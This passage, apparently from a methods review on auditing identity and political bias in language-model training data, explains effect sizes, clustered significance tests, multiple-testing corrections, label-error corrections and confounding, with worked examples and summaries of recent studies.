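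Dividing by the standard error creates a smaller problem with very common words such as "the", which can get high z-scores from slight differences in style. Monroe and colleagues therefore set α in proportion to how often each word occurs in a larger background corpus, which statisticians call an informative prior. "The" is about as common in the background as in the text under study, so its added count is large relative to its own count and pulls its ratio towards 1. A word that is much more common in the text under study than in the background gets a relatively small added count and keeps most of its difference.

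They tested the methods on US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by the difference in proportions, "to" came out as strongly Democratic and "the" as strongly Republican. Ranking by smoothed log-odds put "bankruptcy" and "Chinese" near the top. With the z-score and the informative prior, the Republican list included "infant" and "brutal", which are obviously connected to the debate. Researchers still use this method, and *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) applied it to stories that language models wrote involving different castes and religions.

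### Significance in a very large corpus

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no association, and asks how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. That probability is the p-value. For two proportions, the test uses

z = (p_A − p_B) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

where p is the negative share in both groups together, here 13.5%. The z-score of 6.2 corresponds to a p-value of about one in two billion.

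Suppose the auditor collects a hundred times as much text and finds the same rates, with 150,000 negative sentences out of a million for A and 120,000 out of a million for B. The difference is still 3 points and the rate ratio still 1.25, but z is about 62, because z grows with the square root of the sample size. With a hundredth of the original text, 15 negative sentences out of 100 for A and 12 out of 100 for B, the effect size is again the same, but z is 0.6 and the result is not significant.

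At a million sentences per group, even a difference between 12.1% and 12.0% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Kilgarriff argues that this is bound to happen with language, because people don't choose words at random and almost any two things are at least slightly related. He compares it to supermarket purchases. A thousand shopping trips wouldn't reveal a link between buying cat food and buying shoe polish, but a billion probably would, if only because both sell slightly better in some weather or to some kinds of customer. An auditor therefore learns little from a significant result in a huge corpus.

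A significance test is relevant when the auditor has only a sample of the corpus, or wants to draw conclusions about a wider body of writing, such as next year's web pages. If the 20,000 sentences are all the sentences in the corpus that name either group, the 3-point difference in labels has no sampling error, and the remaining uncertainty comes from wrong labels.

### Sentences from the same document

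The z-score of 6.2 also assumes that all 20,000 sentences are independent, but sentences from the same document often aren't. An article about a murder may name the suspect's nationality in 20 sentences, most of them negative, and those 20 sentences are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20.

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how much more alike two sentences from the same document are than two from different documents. It is 0 if sharing a document makes no difference and 1 if all sentences in a document have the same label. With m sentences per document, the variance of an estimated rate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

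design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 sentences per document and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The 10,000 sentences about each group then contain as much information as about 3,450 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, or about 1.7, and z falls from 6.2 to about 3.6. If ρ were 1, the design effect would be 20 and z would be 1.4, which is not significant. These figures apply when each document names only one group. When documents name both, z usually falls less, because a gloomy article lowers both groups' scores.

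*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme case. In 409 works of British fiction, male authors used the name "Matilda" 408 times and female authors 169 times. A chi-squared test, which is nearly equivalent to the z-test above for this kind of table, gave a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men are in one book. A test that treated each text as a unit gave a p-value of 0.78, so there is no reason to think that male authors in general use the name more.

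They then checked how often such errors occur by repeatedly splitting the fiction texts at random into two sets of 200, so that any difference between the sets was due to chance. A valid test should give p-values below 0.05 in 5% of such splits, below 0.10 in 10%, and so on. The chi-squared test clearly departed from this pattern for 57.6% of the 3,302 words they tried. A test that resampled whole texts did so for 3.6% of them, all infrequent words concentrated in few texts.

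A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. In *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora*, Bestgen randomly reshuffled the texts of five national collections of English 10,000 times. At the threshold of about two in a billion, only about ten reshufflings should have produced any significant words. All 10,000 did, with an average of 170 each, even after a filter removed words concentrated in a few parts of a collection.

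Kilgarriff had done a similar experiment with random halves of a British corpus, and concluded that significance tests are rarely useful for this kind of work. Lijffijt and colleagues object that the problem comes from treating words as independent, and that a test based on whole texts avoids it, which their results support. But a difference of a tenth of a point can be significant under a better test and still be too small to matter, so Kilgarriff's warning about very large samples still holds.

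The most general solution is to resample documents, a method called the bootstrap. For the A/B table, with 500 documents about each group, it works like this:

1. Draw 500 documents at random from those about A, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for B.
2. Calculate the difference in negative rates from all the sentences in the drawn documents.
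3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. The rest give a 95% interval.

Because each document's sentences stay together, the auditor doesn't need to estimate ρ. A permutation test is similar, but shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the documents and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the observed one. Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, recommends this for comparing word frequencies, and notes that researchers routinely ignore the clustering of words within texts. Some newer audits account for this clustering. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests whether a model was trained on particular texts, splits documents into chunks for measurement but draws conclusions about whole documents.

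Resampling documents doesn't help when the same news-agency story appears on 50 websites, because the program treats the copies as 50 separate documents. The auditor has to find the copies first. Computing a short fingerprint of each document makes exact copies easy to detect, and searching for long shared sequences of words can find near-copies. The auditor can then delete all but one copy, or keep them all and always draw them together. The choice depends on the question. A model trained on the corpus is trained on all 50 copies, so they belong in a description of its training data, but they are only one piece of evidence about how journalists write about group A. The same reasoning applies to pages from one website that share an author or a template.

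### Many tests at once

Audits usually compare more than two groups. The 63 nationality keywords that Udagawa and colleagues used form 1,953 pairs. Even if no pair really differed, a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 98 of them on average. An auditor who published only the ten most striking would make chance results look like convincing evidence of prejudice.

Two corrections are in common use. Suppose an auditor compares five groups with the average for all groups and gets these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

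| Group | p-value | Holm limit | Significant under Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant under Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | yes | 1 × 0.05/5 = 0.01 | yes |
| D | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | yes | 2 × 0.05/5 = 0.02 | yes |
| E | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | no | 3 × 0.05/5 = 0.03 | yes |
| F | 0.045 | 0.05/2 = 0.0250 | no | 4 × 0.05/5 = 0.04 | no |
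| G | 0.300 | 0.05/1 = 0.0500 | no | 5 × 0.05/5 = 0.05 | no |

C, D, E and F would all count as significant without a correction. The strictest correction, Bonferroni, compares every p-value with 0.05/5 and would leave only C significant.

The method in Holm's *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (1979) first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is five here. If that test passes, four remain, so the limit for the next smallest p-value is 0.05/4. At the first failure, the procedure stops, and that test and all the remaining ones count as not significant. Here E's p-value of 0.020 is above its limit of 0.0167 (0.05/3), so only C and D are significant. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, however the tests are related to each other.

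*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) describes a procedure that instead limits the expected share of false findings among all findings. It starts with the largest p-value and works upwards through the table until one is at or below its limit. That p-value and all smaller ones count as significant, even if a smaller one misses its own limit. Here 0.300 and 0.045 fail, but 0.020 is below its limit of 0.03, so C, D and E all pass. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some, but not all, kinds of dependence.

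Holm's method suits an audit that makes a few specific accusations, for example that a corpus is hostile to three named nationalities, because a single false one would do harm. When the audit instead searches thousands of words for candidates that someone will then read in context, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is a better fit. A few false leads do little harm there, and Holm's method would miss too many real ones.

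For either method, the auditor has to decide which tests to correct together. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in models' answers, applied Benjamini–Hochberg to the words within each comparison but not across models, measures or its nine subject areas. The researchers acknowledged this and treated patterns across subject areas as descriptive. Corrections can also require more resampling. With 1,953 pairs, Holm's first limit is about 0.000026, and a permutation test needs at least 39,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small.

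### What a sound audit reports

Before looking at the counts, the auditor should fix the hypothesis by writing down which groups to compare, what counts as negative, how to treat copies and which test to use. Each choice can affect the result, as the conflicting sentiment scores for The Pile suggest. An auditor without a hypothesis can explore one half of the corpus and test the resulting ideas on the other half, provided that no document appears in both, even as a copy. Bestgen goes further and suggests using chi-squared values only to find words worth a closer look, with no claims about significance.

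The main result should be an effect size with an interval. For the invented table, the difference is 3 points, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 3.9 if all sentences are independent and from 1.4 to 4.6 with the design effect of 2.9. The wider interval still excludes zero, but the gap could be trivial or fairly large. An interval also makes a null result more informative, because "no significant difference" alone could mean that the gap is below half a point or that the sample was too small to detect a gap of 10 points.

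A rate of 15% is meaningless without a comparison group, which the IBM scores lacked for regard. The choice of group also affects the result. If people write unusually warmly about group B, group A may look badly treated compared with B but ordinary compared with the average of 60 nationalities.

Finally, the auditor should run the same analysis on placebo markers, which should have no link to stance. Monroe and colleagues did this with Senate speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no partisan difference. A version of their method designed to ignore weak differences found only a handful of slightly partisan words. An auditor of nationalities could compare sentences that mention Tuesday with sentences that mention Thursday, or split the documents about A into random halves. In a very large corpus, even the weekdays will probably differ significantly, so the sizes of the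 differences are more informative than the p-values. The gap between A and B is not unusual if pairs of weekdays often differ by 3 points, but if they never differ by more than half a point, the gap needs an explanation, which may still be a confounder such as topic.

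## How an audit can find a bias that is not there, or miss one that is

Confidence intervals and significance tests account for random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Other errors stay the same size however much text the auditor collects, and they can create a false gap between two groups or cancel a real one.

### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Suppose that 10% of the sentences about group A are truly negative, and so are 10% of those about group B. A classifier catches 80% of the negative sentences about either group, but it wrongly flags 15% of the harmless sentences about A and only 5% of those about B. For 1,000 sentences about each group, the counts are:

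| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly negative sentences | 100 | 100 |
| Negative sentences that the classifier flags | 80 | 80 |
| Harmless sentences | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless sentences that the classifier flags | 135 | 45 |
| All flagged sentences | 215 (21.5%) | 125 (12.5%) |

The auditor finds a 9-point gap where none exists. Harmless sentences are nine times as common as negative ones, so the false alarms about A outnumber the real cases. The classifier still labels 89% of the 2,000 sentences correctly, so the auditor would not notice the problem from its overall accuracy.

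The same fault can hide a real gap. Suppose 20% of the sentences about A and 10% of those about B are truly negative, and the classifier's false-alarm rates are reversed, at 5% for A and 15% for B. It then flags 20% of the sentences about A and 21.5% of those about B, so A appears to get slightly better treatment.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review a correction that dates from 1978. It starts from the fact that the observed rate mixes real cases with false alarms:

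observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test catches, here 80%. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For A, this is (21.5 − 15)/(80 − 15) = 6.5/65, or 10%. For B, it is (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 7.5/75, which is also 10%.

The auditor has to measure the error rates separately for each group. If the auditor uses the average false-alarm rate of 10% for both, the corrected rates are 16.4% for A and 3.6% for B. That gap of almost 13 points is worse than the 9-point gap before the correction.

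Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same danger when one language model grades the answers of two others. On a set of biology questions, both graders Fiedler tried were much less reliable on one model's answers than on the other's. A correction that assumed a grader's error rates were the same for both models reversed the result, and its interval wrongly favoured the weaker model.

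Even with separate error rates, the corrected figure can be very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues apply the formula to HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. The raw rate is 5.3% and the corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty arises because the false-alarm rate comes from only 32 people without HIV. The formula also assumes that error rates measured on one kind of text hold for another, but rates from news articles may be wrong for forum posts.

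### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids estimating sensitivity and false-alarm rates. It averages the machine's predictions over a large sample, then subtracts the average error that people find by checking a small sample.

Suppose people label a random 1,000 sentences about each group, and the machine labels those and another 10,000. For A, the people would typically find that the machine flagged 135 harmless sentences and missed 20 negative ones. It therefore overcounted by 115 sentences, or 11.5 percentage points, and subtracting that from its rate of 21.5% gives 10%. For B, they would typically find that it flagged 45 harmless sentences and missed 20 negative ones. That is an overcount of 2.5 points, and subtracting it from the machine's rate of 12.5% also gives 10%.

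The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √( v_error/n + v_machine/N )

where n is the number of human-labelled sentences, N is the number with only a machine label, v_error is the variance of the machine's errors and v_machine is the variance of its labels. For B, the interval is ±1.7 points, slightly better than the ±1.9 that the 1,000 human labels would give by themselves. For A, the machine makes so many errors that the interval is ±2.5 points, and the auditor would have done better to ignore it.

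*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the machine labels a weight that depends on how informative they are. With the best weights, the intervals in this example would be about ±1.7 points for A and ±1.4 for B. Even so, the 10,000 machine labels for A add only as much precision as about 260 more human labels would.

The auditor must also keep the human-labelled sentences out of the classifier's training data. Otherwise, the classifier's errors will look smaller than they are and the intervals will be too narrow, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026).

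A related method, design-based supervised learning, gives every sentence its own corrected value. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, calculate it as

corrected value = g + (R/π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted human label, based on the machine's label and other facts such as the group. Y is the person's actual label (1 for negative, 0 for harmless). R is 1 if a person has read the sentence and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of choosing that sentence for a person to read.

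In the example, a flag on a sentence about A is right only 37% of the time (80 out of 215), compared with 64% for B. A flagged sentence about A that nobody has read gets a value of 0.37. Suppose people read one sentence in ten. A flagged sentence about A that a person reads gets a value of 0.37 + 10 × (0 − 0.37), or about −3.3, if it is harmless, and about 6.7 if it is negative. These values make no sense as labels for single sentences, but their average is correct because each sentence that a person reads also represents nine that nobody has read.

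This holds even if the predictions are poor, as long as the auditor knows π for every sentence and π is never zero. The auditor can therefore send people more sentences about rare groups, or more of the flagged sentences. The auditor can also use the corrected values in a regression that includes the group, the topic and the website.

In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, the machine labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real dataset of toxic comments, a language model labeled 57% of the comments correctly, and its estimate of the share that were toxic was off by 35 percentage points. Their correction, using 100 human labels, removed the bias, and its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. But its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone,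 so adding the language model's labels barely improved the estimate.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets. Design-based supervised learning usually came closer to the result of having experts label everything. On a misinformation dataset, however, it did worse than using the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. If every group needs that many, an audit of 63 nationalities needs at least 12,600 expert labels.

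All these corrections assume that the human labels are correct. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, relax this assumption for projects in which ordinary annotators label a sample and an expert settles some of the cases. Their method corrects the annotators' labels using the expert's decisions, then uses the corrected labels to correct the machine's errors. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone, as long as the annotators' labels were informative. But if the expert is prejudiced against group A, the correction will reproduce that prejudice.

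### Whether real labellers have such leanings

Labelling errors often change conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with different language models and prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. The errors led to a wrong conclusion in 31% to 50% of cases, even with highly capable models. For an audit, the main concern is errors that depend on the identity group.

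Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets, which gave them 38 classifiers. They compared the classifiers' scores for sentences that expressed different identities, mostly in pairs that were otherwise the same. Of the classifiers, 61% gave male identities significantly higher scores, and 24% favoured female ones. For religion, 61% favoured Muslim identities and 24% Hindu ones. For nationality, 50% favoured Bangladeshi identities and 26% Indian ones.

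These percentages count significant differences in scores. The test set has more than 25,000 pairs for explicitly stated gender alone, so even differences too small to change any label can be significant. When Das and colleagues compared the final labels instead, they found a significant link with gender in 24% of the classifiers, against 85% for the scores. The label test ignored the pairing, so it may have missed some links, but an auditor who counts labels should give the label test more weight.

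A classifier's bias would also be hard to predict from its training examples. Classifiers trained on two of the datasets favoured women when the starting model was multilingual, and men when it was Bengali.

The evidence on stance is more limited. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) asked five older, mostly small models whether posts supported or opposed a politician or policy. They compared how often the models recognised a stance in different kinds of writing, which amounts to comparing sensitivity.

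The clearest gaps were between simple and complex writing. Several models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts, and for Mistral the gap reached about 40 percentage points. But the dataset has fewer than 200 posts against marijuana, and only some of those are simply written.

In their abstract, Dubreuil and colleagues report a link between African American English and opposition to Donald Trump, but only one of the five models showed it, and weakly. They had just 339 tweets in the dialect, or about 56 for each combination of three politicians and two stances. With so few tweets, gaps of several points could easily be due to chance, and a real bias of that size could go unnoticed.

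Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) ran a much larger test in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They wrote roughly 1,000 sentences for each of several tasks, such as judging whether a country is diplomatically credible. Each sentence contains enough evidence to settle the label, whichever name appears in it. For example, if a country's funding claims fail when its partners try to verify them, the right answer is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. They inserted the names of 984 politicians, 1,200 companies and the world's countries, and ran the sentences through 16 open models in three languages.

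The names affected the models' answers. Western countries scored higher on average than countries in the Global South, and left-wing and centrist politicians scored higher than right-wing ones. Sweden had the highest score among countries (+0.62) and North Korea the lowest (−1.26). The direction of the effect could depend on the task. Israel scored above average on three tasks but well below average when the models were asked whether it had broken international law.

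The scores rank the names but don't measure how many labels a name would change. For each sentence, the researchers subtracted the average over all names and divided by the spread between names. If changing the name hardly affected the result for a sentence, that spread would be tiny, and a trivial difference could produce a large score. An auditor therefore can't convert North Korea's score of −1.26 into a false-alarm rate.

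Still, anyone who used such a model to measure how a corpus describes North Korea would partly be measuring the model's own bias. An auditor can check for this by swapping the names in real sentences from the corpus and counting how many labels change. Another check is to replace every name with a neutral placeholder before labelling, but surnames, cities and dialect may still reveal the group. An auditor also needs human labels for each group, because sentences about one group may be harder to label for reasons unrelated to the name.

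### Groups that appear in different kinds of text

Even perfect labels can mislead if two groups appear in different kinds of writing. Suppose that 60% of sentences in crime news are negative, against 10% in all other text, and that this is true for both groups. The groups differ only in where writers mention them:

| | Share that is negative | Sentences about A | Sentences about B |
|---|---|---|---|
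| Crime news | 60% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Other text | 10% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| All text | | 10,000, of which 50% negative | 10,000, of which 20% negative |

Overall, A's share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%, and B's is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Genre explains the entire 30-point gap, since A and B have the same share within crime news and within other text.

To adjust for genre, the auditor calculates what each group's rate would be if both had the same mix of genres:

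adjusted rate for A = Σ w(genre) × P(negative | A, genre)

The weights w are the same for both groups and add up to 1. With half the weight on each genre, the adjusted rate is 35% for both A and B. An auditor can also use a regression to adjust for many topics at once, or compare texts about A and B on the same subject.

Genre can also hide hostility. Suppose writers are 10 points more negative about A in both genres, so that A's negative rates are 70% in crime news and 20% in the other genre, while B's are still 60% and 10%. If only 20% of A's mentions are in crime news, compared with 80% of B's, A's overall negative rate is 30% and B's is 50%. A seems to get much better treatment than B, although it gets worse treatment in each genre.

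A single website can have the same effect as a genre. If one hostile site supplies 20% of the sentences about A, and 90% of those are negative compared with 10% elsewhere, A's overall negative rate is 26%. Without that site, it would be 10%. An auditor who reports only the 26% gives the impression that web writers in general dislike A, when a developer could solve most of the problem by dropping one site.

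### When adjusting hides the pattern that matters

The adjusted figure can miss a bias because a language model trains on the unadjusted text, in which 80% of A's mentions are in crime news. Half of the text about A is negative, so if a prompt names A and gives no hint of the genre, the model may continue it negatively about half of the time. The model could learn the 30-point gap even though no individual writer treated A unfairly, and an auditor who reported a gap of zero would have missed it.

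The genre mix may itself result from prejudice. If editors report crimes by members of A and ignore similar crimes by members of B, genre is part of how A gets a bad reputation. Statisticians call such a factor a mediator, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

The figures answer different questions:

| Question | What to compare | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
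| How much negative text surrounds the group's name? | All text | 50% | 20% |
| Do writers describe the group more negatively in the same kind of text? | Crime news | 60% | 60% |
| | Other text | 10% | 10% |
| Do writers mention the group mostly in crime news? | Share of mentions in crime news | 80% | 20% |

The overall gap is relevant to what a model might learn from the name alone. The comparison within genres is relevant to whether the writers are prejudiced, and to what a model might learn about A when the context makes the genre clear, as in a recipe. Counting text can't show how closely models follow either figure.

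The answers also affect what a developer should do. In this example, A's crime stories are no more negative than B's, so there is no excess hostility to filter out. To bring A's rate down to 20%, the developer would have to add 30,000 sentences about A from other kinds of text, or delete 7,500 of its 8,000 sentences from crime news. Deleting them would remove accurate reporting and leave only 2,500 sentences about A.

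An auditor can also miss a bias by adjusting for topic too finely. "Crime news" covers shoplifting and terrorism, so a gap within it may still come from the kinds of crime, which is a reason to divide it further. But if the auditor keeps dividing until the sentences in each group share words such as "arrested" and "violent", the adjustment removes the negative descriptions that the audit is meant to measure. In the extreme case, the auditor compares identical sentences and finds no gap, however biased the corpus is. It is safer to choose a few broad categories in advance and report the gap with and without adjusting for them.

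### Reporting an insult and endorsing it

A sentence can contain an insult to a group without endorsing it. "The court fined him for calling her a filthy immigrant" reports an insult, and "Nobody should call immigrants filthy" condemns one. A word list would flag both sentences as negative, and a classifier may too.

Even human labels can blur the distinction between negative sentiment and hostility towards a group. A widely used set of test sentences includes one, labelled "negative", in which the speaker is sick of the stereotypes about a racial group. The label is reasonable for sentiment, since the speaker is annoyed, but an auditor would be wrong to count the sentence as hostility towards the group.

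An audit that counts insults can overstate hostility more for one group than for another, because some groups have more people who publicly defend them. Suppose that 12% of the sentences about group A and 5% of those about group B contain an insult, but that the writer endorses the insult in only 4% of the sentences about each group. The corpus is equally hostile to both groups, and the 7-point difference arises because writers more often report or object to insults against A.

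To separate sentences that express hostility towards a group from those that only report it, the auditor can ask labellers whether each sentence contains a hostile claim about the group, who makes the claim, and whether the writer agrees with it. Labellers often need the surrounding paragraph, since a quotation may begin several sentences earlier. Irony and the friendly use of slurs within a group are harder to label, and labellers from outside the group may get them wrong.

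Insults that a writer condemns may still affect a model, because learning to predict the next word in such a sentence involves learning that the insult and the group go together, even if the model also learns that decent people object. It therefore makes sense to report both the 12% and the 4%, without calling the 12% hostility.

### Groups that writers name only when it seems unusual

Linguists use the term markedness for stating a person's group only when it is not the default, a habit already seen in Wikidata. English-language writers tend to mention that a chief executive is a woman, or Black, but not that one is a white man.

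A keyword search can give a badly distorted estimate of how often a corpus is negative about a group, because it finds only the sentences that name the group. Suppose a corpus contains a million sentences about white people, 10% of them negative. Only 10,000 of the million mention that the person is white, mostly in articles about racial conflict, and 25% of those are negative. The search would report a rate of 25% instead of 10%.

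Markedness may also distort the labels. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, inserted the names of six racial and ethnic groups into ready-made sentences and ran them through sentiment classifiers built from ten language models. Some of the sentences only gave a person's occupation, such as "a White cartoonist", so any label other than neutral was a mistake. They measured false alarms, which, as in the worked example, are harmless sentences that the classifier labelled negative.

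On one of the three sets of sentences, most of the models made significantly more false alarms about white people than about the average group. The pattern was similar but less consistent on the other two sets. It also appeared when the researchers prompted models directly instead of training classifiers, so classifier training wasn't the cause.

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are really prejudiced against white people. They suggest that phrases like "a White cartoonist" are rare in the training text, so the models handle them badly. This is plausible, and they found similar irregularities for the default groups in gender and sexuality. But they didn't test the explanation. Testing it would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group equally often.

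The finding may also help explain why "white" had the largest share of negative labels among the seven racial and ethnic keywords that Udagawa and colleagues tested. They used Mixtral to label the sentences. Kohankhaki and colleagues did not examine Mixtral, but a labeller with the same fault would inflate that share even if the sentences were harmless. Finding people by name, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did, would reduce the problem.

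### Accurate reports and prejudice

A corpus may describe a country negatively because bad things happened there. Most sentences about a country during a civil war will be grim, and a corpus with cheerful ones instead would be less accurate. The same applies to companies. Elbouanani and colleagues found that TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima nuclear plant, was among the lowest-scoring companies in their study, and they suggest that coverage of the disaster may explain the low score.

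An auditor can't tell accuracy from prejudice by counting words, because that requires facts from outside the corpus. If members of group A appear in 40% of a country's news stories about burglary, the coverage is proportionate if they commit 40% of the burglaries, but suggests bias if they commit 10%. In practice the auditor would have only arrest or conviction figures, which are biased too if the police watch group A more closely.

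An accurate average can also lead to unfair treatment. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world. But each of their sentences contains the evidence for the right label. If a country's reputation overrides that evidence, the model mislabels the sentence, even if the country deserves its reputation. A lender makes the same mistake by turning down a reliable applicant because of the default rate in the applicant's neighbourhood. An audit can therefore find an association that is correct but that a developer would not want a model to apply to individuals.

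### Groups that no keyword finds

An audit can also miss hostility because it never finds the relevant sentences. One of the Bengali classifiers that Das and colleagues tested scored the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" 0.98 out of 1 when it used "pani", the usual word for water in Bangladesh, and 0.11 when it used "jol", the usual word in India. Neither version mentions a nationality, so a search for "Indian" and "Bangladeshi" would miss both.

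In the same way, a keyword search of a corpus would miss rude replies to posts in a particular dialect, and writers who want to avoid moderators may use code words. The audit can then find that the named group is treated fairly while failing to count the worst material.

Irrelevant search results, such as "Asian" passages about noodles, can also hide a gap. Suppose 20% of the sentences about Asian people are negative, compared with 10% for another group. If half of the "Asian" results are about food, and only 2% of those are negative, the measured rate is 11%, and the 10-point gap looks like 1 point. An auditor can detect irrelevant results by having people read a random sample of the results for each keyword. That sample can't show how much relevant text the search missed. To estimate that, the auditor also has to sample sentences from the rest of the corpus and have people who know the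 group's names and ways of speaking read them.

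## Whether models repeat the leanings of their training data

Even a flawless audit of training data cannot show whether a model has picked up the text's leanings. To find out, researchers have to measure the corpus and the model on the same scale and see how closely the scores agree. A few teams have done this for politics, gender and medicine. Most compared existing corpora with existing models, so their evidence is correlational.

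### Political documents

Ceron and colleagues chose three families of open models whose training data don't overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Two large language models labelled each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral by American standards. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection:

| Collection | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
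|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferences between answers | Post-training of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

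The post-training data contain less political material than the pretraining data, but that material is more one-sided. Some of it may not be political in the usual sense. One frequent topic combines words such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect" with "assistant" and "request", which suggests an assistant declining to stereotype a group.

The ratio for Dolma 3 has a 95% interval from 1.73 to 1.82, which covers only sampling error. In a test on American news, the labelling models marked 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. Their false-alarm rate must be lower in Dolma 3, where they flagged only 6% of all documents, but even a 2% rate would account for almost a third of those flagged. A second test set, drawn from Dolma, can't be used to estimate the rate because it contains no neutral documents. The models also missed 41% of the left-leaning news articles and 25% of the right-leaning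 ones, so the true imbalance could be larger than the table suggests.

As a check, the researchers counted documents from news outlets with a known leaning. Between 80% and 86% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list (79%) lean left, so the makeup of the list could explain most of that result.

### Political stance in the text and in the answers

A ratio of left to right documents can't be compared directly with a model's answers, so Ceron and colleagues also measured stance on eight policy issues. Four are policies that the left tends to support: a larger welfare state, more environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society. The right tends to support the others, which are free-market economics, spending restraint, law and order, and stricter immigration rules. GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each document supported or opposed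 each policy. The score for a corpus is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In the sample from The Pile, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a stance of 748/1,374, or 0.54. On stricter immigration rules, the counts were 459 and 533, for a stance of −0.07. Neutral documents drop out of the formula, so the score of 0.54 depends on fewer than 1% of the sampled documents.

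To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare on at least three days a week. They used six versions of each statement, including a negated one, paired each version with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers per pairing, for 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on an issue is its average answer, from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support.

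They then calculated the correlation, r, between the eight stances of a model and the eight stances of its training data:

| Model | Training data | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| OLMo 3, after example answers | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| OLMo 3, after preference training | Preferences | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
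| OLMo 3, final assistant | Preferences | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average is 0.88. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers. Pythia is a base model and often fails to answer the question. It was the only model that leaned slightly towards stricter immigration rules, although the documents in The Pile lean slightly against them.

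### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues call most of these intervals tight, but 0.46 to 0.98 covers everything from a moderate link to a nearly perfect one. The width follows from the number of issues. A standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

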